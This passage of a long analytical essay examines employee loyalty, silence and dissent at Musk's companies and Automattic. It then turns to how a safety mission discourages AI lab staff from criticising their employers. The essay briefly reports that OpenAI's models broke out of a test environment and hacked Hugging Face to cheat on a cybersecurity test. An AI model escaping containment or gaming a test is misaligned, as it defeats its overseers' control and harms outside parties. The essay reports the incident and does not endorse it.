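The ultimatum selected for willingness to accept Musk's conditions, which isn't quite the same as loyalty to him. It also shocked Twitter's staff, most of whom had joined under other managers, whereas engineers who apply to SpaceX know they will be working for Musk. *Elon Musk's 'hardcore' Twitter culture is backfiring* (Wagner and Alba, 2022) reported that more of the staff refused than Musk had expected, and this difference may help explain why.

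Twitter also lost skilled people in the departures, including a high proportion of the engineers who maintained the service, according to Axios' *Twitter disarray deepens as Musk ultimatum drives away key workers* (2022). Their willingness to leave had some effect on Musk, who relaxed his rule against remote work shortly before the deadline (Wagner and Alba, 2022, *Elon Musk softens his remote-work mandate at Twitter*). Within days, Prakash reported, Twitter dismissed even some sales staff who had clicked yes to stay.

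### SpaceX's open letter

In June 2022, SpaceX employees circulated an open letter calling Musk's public behaviour a distraction and an embarrassment. They wanted executives to condemn his behaviour and separate the company from his personal brand. Axios' *Reports* (2022) quotes their complaint that his messages did not reflect "our work, our mission, or our values". The employees seem to have been loyal to SpaceX's mission rather than to Musk personally.

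The Verge counted 404 signatures on the letter, about 3% of SpaceX's workforce of roughly 12,000 (Space Explored, 2022). SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told staff that the company had dismissed a number of those involved. She said the letter had made colleagues feel "uncomfortable, intimidated and bullied" by pressing them to sign something they didn't believe. Some OpenAI employees later described similar pressure to sign the letter supporting Altman, but OpenAI is not known to have dismissed anyone for organising it.

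SpaceX eventually dismissed eight engineers over the letter. Removing eight people from a workforce of 12,000 hardly changes the mix of opinions. The dismissals probably had a larger effect as a warning to the other signatories that they could lose their jobs for criticising Musk.

The engineers still don't have a ruling on whether SpaceX broke the law. Fortune (2024) reported that in January 2024 a regional director of the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees most private employers, accused the company of illegally interrogating, surveilling and retaliating against workers. SpaceX sued the agency, arguing that its structure was unconstitutional, and a federal appeals court paused the case.

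The board dropped the case in February 2026. Another agency, the National Mediation Board, had decided that SpaceX fell under its jurisdiction, which covers railways and airlines, because going to space includes air travel. Bloomberg's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk’s SpaceX* (2026) explains that the labour board protects workers who act together to improve their conditions, with or without a union, but the law for railway and airline workers has no equivalent protection. SpaceX employees who wrote a similar letter now would therefore take a greater legal risk.

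The eight engineers also sued SpaceX and Musk in 2024, alleging sexual harassment and retaliation. They say Musk ordered their dismissal, and SpaceX denies their allegations. On November 10, 2026, a federal appeals court let them pursue the case in court even though they had signed private arbitration agreements (Brittain, 2026, *SpaceX must face sex-bias claims after appeals court rejects arbitration request*). The vote was 2–1 (Holland, 2026, *Sexual harassment claims can trump SpaceX’s arbitration clauses*). The judges relied on a 2022 law that lets people take sexual harassment disputes to court. They held that the engineers did not first have to prove their claims would survive a motion to dismiss (McKay, 2026, *SpaceX Loses Appeal to Force Sexual Harassment Lawsuit Into Private Arbitration*). They did not decide whether the allegations were true.

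### Critics at Tesla and co-founders at xAI

Matthew LaBrot, a sales manager who had worked at Tesla for more than five years, launched a website called Tesla Employees Against Elon in late April 2025. He blamed Musk for the company's falling sales. Tesla dismissed him three days later, according to *Tesla employee fired after saying, ‘The problem is Elon’* (Ferris, 2025). The company allegedly told him that he had used its resources to build a website that "did not align with the company's perspective" (Climate One's *He Started Tesla Employees Against Elon. Then Got Fired*). LaBrot said he had been willing to lose what he called his "dream job" (Hetzner, 2025, *Tesla manager claims he was fired*).

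Earlier that year Tesla had fired another manager, Jared Ottmann, after he criticised Musk on social media for joking about Nazis (Hetzner, 2025, *Tesla manager who spoke up against Elon Musk’s Nazi joke*). Both dismissals conflict with Musk's stated support for free speech. The New York Times' *Tesla fires a manager who criticised Elon Musk on social media* (2025) points out that he has offered to fund lawsuits by people whose employers fired them for posts on X. The two cases don't show that Tesla is unusually intolerant, because many companies would dismiss a manager who publicly attacked the chief executive.

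Even the co-founders Musk had chosen for xAI, his AI company, left. Six had gone by February 2026, five of them within a year (Curry, 2026, *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*). By March 28 all 11 had reportedly left, including Ross Nordeen, whom Business Insider had called Musk's "right-hand operator" (The Next Web, 2026, *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company*). Some may have left under pressure, since Musk had said the company was "not built right the first time around".

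The departures at xAI are evidence against the simple account that Musk keeps only loyalists, because in that case one would expect his earliest colleagues to stay the longest. But outsiders learned little from the departures. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, who left in February, both spoke well of the company, and Ba thanked Musk. Their praise may have been sincere, but people who leave a start-up often keep shares in it and have reason to be polite. Either way, xAI lost the people who were probably best placed to contradict Musk.

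### Automattic's offers to staff who disagreed

Matt Mullenweg selected employees by opinion much more openly. In October 2024, during Automattic's legal fight with WP Engine, he offered employees who disagreed with him $30,000 or six months' salary, whichever was higher, to resign at once, with no possibility of returning. The 159 people who accepted made up 8.4% of the company, and nearly 80% of them worked in its WordPress divisions. Mullenweg wrote that the rest had given up $126 million to stay, which works out at about $73,000 each. Two weeks later he offered nine months' salary and gave employees about four hours to accept.

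Mullenweg presented these offers as a way out for people who disagreed with him, so cost cutting is a poor explanation for them. Roytburg also attributes the 159 departures to disagreement over the WP Engine dispute. If 20% of the staff had doubted Mullenweg and everyone who took the first offer was a doubter, the doubters' share would have fallen to about 13%. The real effect was probably smaller, since some people who took the money may have already planned to leave. Automattic still had internal critics when its board briefly put Mullenweg on leave in 2026.

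### Other reasons why people stay or go

Most of the fall in Twitter's headcount had more to do with money than loyalty. Musk said the company had been 120 days from bankruptcy, although he had contributed to this by scaring away advertisers and adding $1.5 billion a year in debt costs (Hetzner, 2023, *Elon Musk defends jobs bloodbath at Twitter*). Fortune (2023) reported that he later acknowledged Twitter had made the cuts quickly and "with very little information", and had lost some good people as a result. Managers with so little information could not have identified loyal employees very accurately. The firing of critics and the ultimatum are better evidence of selection for loyalty, but they account for only about a fifth of the roughly 6,000 jobs Twitter had lost by April 2023.

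Pay can also keep doubters in their jobs. Other technology companies were cutting staff in November 2022, so some Twitter employees may have clicked yes just to keep a salary while they looked for another job. At SpaceX and Tesla, people who leave can lose shares they have not yet fully earned.

Foreign employees may have even less choice. Someone on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally has 60 days after losing a job to find another employer, change status or leave the country. It is unclear how many of those who stayed at Twitter held this visa. Employees who stay because of money or a visa may be as quiet as the founder's admirers, but they might leave quickly for a better offer.

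Belief in the work is probably a stronger explanation at SpaceX than at Twitter, because few other employers build reusable rockets. Space Explored suggests that protest was rare at SpaceX because staff either felt pressure not to speak or loved working for the company. Both may be true. The 404 signatures show that at least some people who had chosen to work for Musk would still criticise him.

### Does demanding commitment improve performance?

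Asking employees to commit or leave can be reasonable. A new owner who wants long hours will get little from people who resent working them, and three months' severance makes it easier for those people to go. Amazon used to offer warehouse workers up to $5,000 to quit, regardless of what they thought of Jeff Bezos, because it believed that staying in an unwanted job was bad for both the worker and the company.

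Platformer's *Nine wild details from the new Elon Musk biography* quotes Isaacson as writing that Musk preferred an environment in which people "felt psychological danger rather than comfort". Under him, Twitter kept running with about a fifth of its former staff, despite its managers' warnings, and SpaceX became the world's leading launch company. Musk's demands may have helped, but SpaceX could also attract unusually able engineers, and Twitter's survival doesn't show that the ultimatum made the remaining staff more productive.

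The performance argument justifies selecting hard workers better than it justifies removing critics. Someone can work 80 hours a week and still tell the chief executive that he is wrong. LaBrot's complaint was that Musk was hurting Tesla's sales, which a board would want to know. At Twitter, Musk fired critics shortly before he emailed everyone else asking them to commit to being "hardcore". Employees could reasonably conclude that this included not criticizing him.

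## How identification with an employer affects speaking up

Employees who feel part of a company may speak up about its problems, but equally attached employees may hide them to protect it. Researchers have found evidence of both reactions. The SpaceX employees who criticised Musk in 2022 seem to have objected because they felt part of the company. A board therefore can't assume that attached employees will tell it about problems.

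### What identification means

*Social identity theory and the organization* (Ashforth and Mael, 1989) defines social identification as a perception of oneness with a group. It argues that people identify more with a distinctive and prestigious group, especially when they are very aware of rival groups, and that identification then leads them to support institutions that embody the group's identity.

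In 1992 Mael and Ashforth published a widely used questionnaire of identification with an organisation, in a study of college alumni. Respondents rate how strongly they agree with six statements, which are adapted to their organisation. Examples include that criticism of the organisation feels like a personal insult, that its successes are their own successes, and that they usually call it "we" rather than "they". None of the six mentions a leader, so an employee who dislikes the founder can still score highly.

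Looking back after 35 years, Ashforth and Mael wrote in *Back to the Future* that they would put less emphasis on what people think about the organisation and more on their feelings and on internalisation, which means adopting its values as their own. This matters for oversight because an employee who has adopted the company's values can judge the founder by them, while one who only feels insulted when the company is criticised may resent the critic.

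### Why voice and silence are not opposites

An employee can score highly on both voice and silence, because they may speak up about some concerns and keep quiet about others. Over a year, for example, an engineer could send managers twenty suggestions about a product but never mention that the founder exaggerated its test results.

Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, pooled earlier research and found a correlation of only −0.15 between how often people speak up and how much they hold back, so one accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other.

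Voice and silence also have different main causes. Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, a summary of the research, reports that the analysis covered 162 papers and compared the belief that speaking up will change something with the belief that it is safe. The first accounted for 67% of the explained variation in voice and the second for 28%. For silence, the first accounted for 11% and the second for 85%. A six-month survey of employees gave similar results. *When is silence golden* (2022), which pooled 168 samples with 63,134 employees, also found that the same factors have different weights for voice and silence.

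A founder's employees could therefore argue constantly about products but never mention the founder's conduct. A director who attended a lively staff meeting might wrongly conclude that employees would also speak up about the founder.

### Climates of silence and unspoken rules

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argued that silence can characterise a whole organisation as well as be an individual choice. In NYU Stern's *SOUNDS OF SILENCE*, they explain that employees tend to believe speaking up would bring them trouble and make no difference. They cite an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

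They also interviewed working MBA students, 85% of whom had at some time felt unable to raise a concern at work. Institute for PR's *Employee Silence and Upward Communication* gives the same percentage for a 2003 study of 40 full-time employees by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin. These were probably the same interviews, in which case the figure represents 34 people. The evidence shows that silence is common but not that identification causes it, since someone who dislikes the company could feel just as unable to speak.

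Deference to the boss can also keep people quiet. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *IMPLICIT VOICE THEORIES*, carried out four studies of what employees take for granted about speaking to superiors, beginning with interviews at a large corporation. From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a blog summary, lists five beliefs that helped to explain silence:

- The boss probably feels attached to whatever the employee wants to criticise.
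- Employees need solid data or a solution before they speak.
- They shouldn't go over the boss's head.
- They shouldn't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will damage their careers.

People who follow these rules aren't necessarily afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as writing that the reluctance is sometimes "a sense of inappropriateness". So even a founder who sincerely asks for criticism may hear little of it. The first rule is especially restrictive at a founder's company, because the founder had a hand in so much of the company. The third discourages employees from approaching directors, since complaining to the board about a chief executive means going over the boss's head.

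### Unethical acts for the company's benefit

Unlike those two lines of research, Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) measured identification in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*. They studied what they call unethical pro-organizational behavior, unethical acts that employees carry out to benefit their organisation. In a questionnaire, they asked people, for instance, whether they would exaggerate the quality of the company's products to customers or withhold damaging information about those products.

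In 2010, Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell predicted that employees who identified strongly with their employer would be more willing to act unethically for its benefit, especially if they believed strongly in returning favours. Two field studies supported the combined effect of identification and this belief, so identification seems to be most dangerous among employees who also feel they owe the company something. Generous employers may create that feeling. Market Basket's staff, for example, had reason to feel indebted after Arthur T. Demoulas used company cash to restore their profit-sharing fund, though nobody has suggested that this made them dishonest with customers.

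The questionnaire measured what people said they would do, and some may have understated their willingness to lie. Still, withholding bad news from customers is similar to withholding it from directors. *Where there is light, there is dark*, a review of the harmful effects of high identification, also warns that employees who identify too strongly may suppress dissent and support unethical acts.

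### Loyalty against fairness

Whistleblowing research covers more serious objections than most research on voice, which usually concerns informal comments to superiors. In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) proposed that potential whistleblowers must choose between fairness, which requires treating everyone alike, and loyalty, which favours people close to them. They tested this in five online studies.

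In the first study, 83 people said how likely they would be to report seven offences, ranging from stealing a dollar from a tip jar to murder. Those who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report (a correlation of 0.28). In two later experiments, people wrote short essays on why fairness is more important than loyalty, or the reverse. Among the 142 people in one experiment, willingness to report on a seven-point scale averaged 4.98 in the fairness group and 4.47 in the loyalty group. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 151 others, the averages were 4.67 and 4.30.

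The paper gives a test statistic of 2.78 for both experiments, but that doesn't match the second experiment's p-value of 0.029. The second experiment's averages imply a statistic of about 2.2, which does match, so the second 2.78 is probably a misprint and the conclusion stands.

The essays mainly affected willingness to report friends and relatives. In the first experiment, the fairness group scored 4.65 for reporting a friend and the loyalty group 3.96, but their scores for reporting a stranger were almost the same (5.48 and 5.37). If this carries over to companies, appeals to loyalty would most discourage the people closest to a founder from speaking up, and they are also likely to know the most.

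The researchers also tested actual reporting. They had 157 online workers write about fairness or loyalty among fellow workers, then showed them careless typing by another worker, whom the researchers had invented. Participants could recommend barring that worker from future studies. The fairness group averaged 4.36 on a seven-point measure of whistleblowing and the loyalty group 3.72. With a difference of that size, about 64% of the fairness group would score above the loyalty group's average. But participants risked nothing by reporting a stranger for careless typing, whereas an employee who reports a founder may lose a career and valuable equity.

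Later evidence makes the effect look less reliable. *Conflicting Loyalties* (van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto, 2025) used a similar essay task in two experiments, with 393 and 192 people, and found no significant overall difference between the loyalty and fairness groups in either. The larger experiment had about a 95% chance of detecting an effect as big as the one in the typing study. Both results leaned in the expected direction, so the effect may be real but smaller.

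The researchers argue that potential whistleblowers often face a conflict between two loyalties. Sophie Zhang, who leaked a memo about politicians' misuse of Facebook after the company fired her, described being caught between her loyalty to the company and to "the world as a whole". In the researchers' second experiment, people who had written about loyalty were more willing to report misconduct from 12 months ago than from 24 hours ago (averages of 5.09 and 4.44). The researchers think distance in time makes people consider the interests of a wider group. But they used a one-sided test, and the difference would not be statistically significant under the more usual two-sided test.

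Hildreth, Gino and Bazerman (2016) found that prompting people to think about loyalty to their group increased their intention to report wrongdoing, according to a later paper by Dungan, Young and Waytz. That result is evidence against a simple conflict between loyalty and reporting. But journals have retracted several of Gino's other papers over doubts about their data, so the finding needs independent replication before it counts as strong evidence.

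### Reporting among federal employees

Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, analyzed a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees. Of those who said they had seen illegal or wasteful activity at work in the year before the survey, 1,764 said they had told someone who could act on it and 1,312 said they had told nobody.

Employees who worried more about loyalty were less likely to have reported wrongdoing. Each extra point on a four-point scale lowered the odds of reporting by about 12%. If an employee at the bottom of the scale had a 60% chance of reporting, an otherwise identical employee at the top would have about a 51% chance. The link became only marginally significant once the researchers accounted for how frequent and costly the wrongdoing was.

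The loyalty scale covered worries such as getting someone in trouble, harming the agency's reputation and seeming disloyal. People can have these worries without identifying with the agency, and some respondents may have cited them afterwards to justify keeping quiet.

Concern for people outside the agency had the strongest association with reporting, with each point on the scale linked to 32% higher odds. But the scale included a statement about being prepared to make enormous sacrifices for the good of the agency. Dungan and colleagues acknowledge that agreeing with this statement could express either loyalty or a wider sense of duty. Devotion to an employer may therefore have encouraged some people to report.

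### When strong identifiers object

The psychologist Dominic Packer proposed in 2008 that people who identify strongly with a group will challenge its norms when they think those norms harm the group. People who identify weakly are more likely to distance themselves, because they care less about fixing the group's problems. Like Hirschman's loyal members, Packer's dissenters object because they want the group to do better.

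Packer and a co-author later tested the idea in four studies. When people who identified strongly with a group recalled past disagreements, they said they had spoken up for the group's sake. In experiments, strongly identified members were willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could harm their group, but not after thinking about how it could harm individuals.

*Redefining Loyalty* (2026) notes that groups often vilify as traitors those who reject their leaders or norms, even though some dissent out of deep commitment. An employee who objects for the company's sake may therefore lose the sense of belonging that prompted the objection.

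Whether employees who identify strongly with their employer speak up also depends on how much influence they think they have. Tangirala and Ramanujam (2008), in *Exploring Nonlinearity in Employee Voice*, studied nurses' sense of personal control, meaning their autonomy and impact at work. According to *From the pages*, the relationship between control and speaking up was U-shaped, so nurses with a moderate sense of control spoke up least.

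*Individual, group, and leader influences on employee communication in high-reliability contexts*, a dissertation that Ramanujam supervised, reports that employees who identified strongly with their employer spoke up more than those who identified weakly when they felt they had a lot of control, but less when they felt they had little. At a company where the founder makes every important decision, the employees who identify with it most might therefore speak up least. This is an extrapolation from a hospital, where speaking up is part of keeping patients safe.

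Meta-analyses generally link commitment to an employer, which is closely related to identification, with speaking up more. But much of this speaking up consists of suggestions for improvement (promotive voice). Boards have more need of warnings about problems (prohibitive voice), and commitment is not equally related to the two. Psych Safety, summarising a 2023 review of the research, reports that giving warnings increases the speaker's anxiety, whereas making suggestions increases pride.

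### Whether the founder seems to help or harm the company

Much of the conflicting evidence makes sense if people who identify strongly with a group do whatever they think is good for it. They may mislead customers to help the group, or challenge its norms to save it. Applied to a founder, this idea leads to the following predictions.

| | Thinks the founder is helping the company | Thinks the founder is harming the company |
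|---|---|---|
| **Strong identifier** | Defends the founder and may hide problems | Objects, if it seems likely to make a difference |
| **Weak identifier** | Goes along without much enthusiasm | Keeps quiet or leaves |

None of these studies tested the predictions on employees deciding whether to support a founder against a board, but the predictions fit two of the cases well. The employees who wrote the SpaceX letter thought Musk was embarrassing the company and criticised him, while OpenAI's staff accused the directors of jeopardising the company's work and turned against them. Both groups could have identified equally strongly with their employer.

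Identification with an employer may do less to encourage speaking up when misconduct benefits the company at other people's expense. A founder who hides a product's dangers may increase sales for years, and an employee who cares only about the company might see no reason to object. Concern for outsiders would give that employee a reason, which may be why it was the best predictor of reporting among federal employees.

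Employees also need evidence that something is wrong. In the federal survey, each extra point of doubt about whether the wrongdoing was serious or provable lowered the odds of reporting by about 17%. A founder who controls what staff know can keep them in doubt, and employees who trust the founder may want more proof than others would.

A board can make reporting easier without weakening employees' attachment to the company. Federal employees who better understood what the government's oversight bodies do were more likely to report wrongdoing, with about 16% higher odds for each point on a four-point scale of understanding. About 80% of those who reported used only internal channels, such as supervisors or their agency's inspector general. At a founder-led company, most internal channels lead to managers who work for the founder, so directors who want to hear from loyal employees need a channel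 that leads to the board.

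## How a mission discourages AI lab staff from weakening their company

Federal employees who cared more about outsiders were more likely to report wrongdoing, but at an AI lab the same concern can be a reason to keep quiet. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone may also think their company has the best chance of preventing it. By that reasoning, damaging the company would endanger the people they want to protect.

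### The argument and its sources

The reasoning needs four premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming, whatever any one company does.
2. Our company is more careful than the rivals that would overtake it.
3. Anything that weakens our company helps those rivals.
4. Helping them would do more harm than public criticism, a resignation or support for outside restraint could do good.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the first premise in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He argued that stopping or even substantially slowing AI is "fundamentally untenable" because the formula for building it is so simple. He also argued that authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democratic countries slowed down.

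The second premise is close to Anthropic's reason for existing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes the company as a middle way between leaving AI to authoritarian powers and building it recklessly fast. He wanted to show that a careful company could succeed commercially, so that AI companies would compete on safety. OpenAI similarly wrote in its 2018 Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence the technology's effect on society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. On either view, the company can do good only while it keeps up with its competitors.

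AI lab staff have described the third premise themselves. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026, writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that many safety researchers feel trapped. If their companies stop, "other, less conscientious people take their place", and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Samuel Marks, who still works at Anthropic, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

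None of these texts tells employees to keep quiet. The argument for building AI becomes an argument for silence only if staff also believe the fourth premise, and there is much less public evidence that they do.

### What employees can check

The first premise, that AI will arrive regardless, is a forecast about several companies and governments, and a lab employee is hardly better placed to make it than a well-informed outsider. The forecast can also be self-fulfilling, because if researchers at every lab keep working on the expectation that the others will, AI will arrive as they predicted. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, found something like this among his colleagues. In *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he told Booth (2026) that many of them shared his fears but had accepted that the race was happening. They thought the best they could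 do was "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible.

Amodei has since changed his emphasis, writing in September that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He still didn't want to halt training, so he hasn't abandoned the first premise. But an employee who believed in January that slowing down was hopeless had good reason to reconsider.

Employees can check only half of the second premise. They see every day how careful their own company is, but labs keep much of their safety work confidential, so employees know rivals mainly from publications and gossip. Coxon was unusual in having worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He said people at Anthropic debated the risks openly, whereas OpenAI was more guarded and had many more staff who were there for the money or hadn't thought about the stakes. He agreed with part of the second premise, but still concluded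 that neither company was acting responsibly.

A good safety record isn't conclusive either. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Benton thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident that severe partly through luck. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio points out that each American company claims to be the only one that will deploy the technology morally. No more than one of them can be right, so staff who believe the claim at the other companies are mistaken.

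Whether the third premise is true depends on what the employee does. A researcher who joins a competitor helps that competitor, but one who joins a university or an outside evaluator doesn't, at least directly. A rule that binds every American lab puts none of them behind the others, although it might help Chinese ones. The argument is a poor reason to oppose outside restraint. Nolan reported that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. By asking for restraint across the industry, they avoided putting their own employers at a disadvantage.

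Some AI lab leaders now want similar limits. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose them. Jakub Pachocki, who resigned from OpenAI in 2023 after the board dismissed Sam Altman, is now the company's chief scientist and favours both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules. One obstacle is that companies could face antitrust suits if they agreed among themselves to slow down, as Benton notes.

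In its Charter, OpenAI promised that if another safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and assist it. An employee who took that promise seriously could not equate the company's lead with its mission.

### When criticism is worth the cost

The fourth premise compares two harms, and an example with invented figures shows what the comparison depends on. Suppose a company and its rival each have a 50% chance of leading the field, and the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if the company leads and 15% if the rival does. Public criticism then drives away some of the company's recruits and customers, which lowers its chance of leading to 48%.

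| | Company's chance of leading | Risk if it leads | Risk if the rival leads | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody criticises | 50% | 10% | 15% | 12.5% |
| Criticism, and the company ignores it | 48% | 10% | 15% | 12.6% |
| Criticism, and the company takes more care | 48% | 9.5% | 15% | 12.4% |

If the company ignores the criticism, the mission argument is right and the critic has made things slightly worse. But the criticism is worthwhile if it leads the company to cut its own risk by just 0.2 percentage points or so. If the rival were far more reckless, with a 40% risk, the cut would have to be 1.25 points. Criticism that also made the rival more careful would be easier to justify.

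Staff are sometimes right that weakening their company would help a more reckless competitor. An engineer who publishes technical details of a powerful model to prove that its safeguards are weak could help such a competitor copy it. Reporting the weakness to the directors or a regulator would do the company much less damage and might be more likely to get the safeguards fixed. Even then, the risk of helping a competitor is often a reason to choose a less damaging way of objecting, rather than to say nothing.

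### How the argument can excuse a leader

Because the argument compares the company only with its rivals, the company can lower its standards and still satisfy it, as long as staff think the rivals are worse. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) notes that Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it fails to control their risks. Someone who accepts the four premises could have cited the pledge as proof of Anthropic's care. The same person could now defend its removal just as easily, on the grounds that halting would only let less careful companies overtake. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly complained that Amodei's January essay essentially affirmed Amodei's commitment to racing on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless.

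Bad news about the company can also strengthen the argument. After a model escapes its test environment, employees may decide that AI is more dangerous than they thought, and that it matters even more that a careful company leads. Fear of rivals may be used in the same way. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026).

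A leader can even agree with a critic and carry on. Days after Coxon resigned, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with him "much more than I disagree with him", according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. Paddo concludes that agreeing required no sacrifice from Amodei and changed nothing. That is a little harsh, because Amodei had also just publicly committed to a slower pace. But although he and Coxon accepted much the same account of the danger, Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might be necessary, while Amodei wanted Anthropic to keep training models at a pace it would largely choose for itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving that choice to a company that is winning the race and preparing to go public, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

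To defend a particular chief executive, employees must also assume that the company would be less careful, or would collapse, without that person. OpenAI's staff relied on a similar assumption in 2023, when they accused the board of undermining the mission. But a race with China does not require a chief executive to mislead directors. Staff could accept all four premises and still want the leader to go if a more honest successor could run the same company.

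Employees hear much of what they know about rival labs from their own leader, so one safeguard is to decide in advance what would change their minds about their company. For example, an employee might decide to stop regarding the company as more careful than its rivals if it released a model that had failed the company's own safety tests. An employee who can't think of anything that would change their mind isn't basing their view on evidence about the company's conduct.

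### Employees who objected for the sake of the mission

Commitment to a mission has also led employees to oppose their leaders. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever told three OpenAI directors that he didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button" for human-level AI, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarises an article in The Atlantic. He seems to have objected because he took the mission seriously, though he later signed the staff letter in the hope of saving the company.

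In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit, opposing a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. They argued that this control was essential to the mission and that OpenAI had used it to recruit people. The next month OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the nonprofit and had been in talks with the company, probably influenced the decision much more than the brief did. The twelve also didn't risk their jobs by opposing the plan, since they had already left OpenAI.

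Coxon's resignation attracted far more attention. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, rather than on safety. On September 8, 2026, he wrote that the two labs were "gambling with our lives". By September 13, the post had 169 million views. Jan Leike's May 2024 post about leaving OpenAI, which said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", had 6 million.

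Coxon's case is useful for testing the mission argument, since he described the argument accurately and left because of it. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so "they must do it themselves, despite the risk". He also gave up money to leave. By his own account, he had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first equity two months later, though he still had equity in OpenAI.

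His testimony has limits. Axios reported that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what pressure might make it do later. Fortune (2026) complained that he had provided no screenshots, emails or specific examples of leaders ignoring warning signs. A board could do little with such a general warning, whereas Sutskever's memo, despite its faults, described particular episodes.

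But people still working at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Mowshowitz called the replies a preference cascade, in which people reveal what they privately believe once enough others have done so. That may be true of some of them, but Hubinger was hardly hiding his concern, since he has worked on these problems for almost a decade, according to Benton, whom he used to manage. Notably, he could publicly warn about his employer's product and keep his job.

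David Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, made a more specific criticism of the company (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he wrote that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He thought this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wanted rigour closer to that of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety practices.

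Robinson could judge half of the second premise very well, because his job was to describe how safe each new product was. His complaint doesn't depend on how OpenAI compares with other labs, since even the most careful lab in the industry could use a method that is bound to fail from time to time.

Other departures are harder to interpret. Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 and published his farewell letter, but Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* described his concerns as hard to work out.

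### Bengio's call to leave

On October 8, 2026, Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers at the frontier labs, many of whom had trained with him or learned from his work. He acknowledges real reasons to stay, including much better access to information and resources. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also admits that he used to believe whatever let him keep doing the work he loved.

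Bengio rejects the claim that America must get ahead of China, or one company ahead of another, because no country or company is prepared to build AI safely. This doesn't quite refute the mission argument, which requires only that the rivals be worse. Bengio differs from the labs in holding that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, so being the safest competitor isn't good enough. Someone who thinks that AI is coming anyway will reply that zero risk is impossible and that a 10% risk is better than 15%.

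Those who stay had partly explained why a month earlier, in response to Coxon. Hubinger said Anthropic was trying its best, and Marks described the fear of less responsible competitors. Amodei gave a fuller defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026. He recalls wondering whether to work on AI at all, and concluding that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He writes that, with many organisations able to build powerful AI, how they do so "matters enormously". This is a good reason to stay for someone who influences how a model is trained, tested or released, but a weaker one for someone whose objections the company can ignore.

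The decision also depends on who would replace the employee. A company that quickly replaces a worried safety researcher with someone equally skilled but less worried loses little except a potential critic, while losing a pretraining researcher who is hard to replace may slow the company down. Bengio's advice therefore seems better for people who make models more capable than for people who make them safer, unless the safety work mainly helps the company release dangerous models sooner.

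Where departing staff go also matters. Benton was moving to METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI systems for danger, because he thinks restraint is unlikely while outsiders can't see what the labs are doing. Bengio runs an alternative, a Montreal nonprofit called LawZero, to which he says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million. He is open about wanting to recruit people, so he has an interest in their leaving the labs, although he had warned about AI for years before he founded LawZero.

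### Testimony, and who is left to give it

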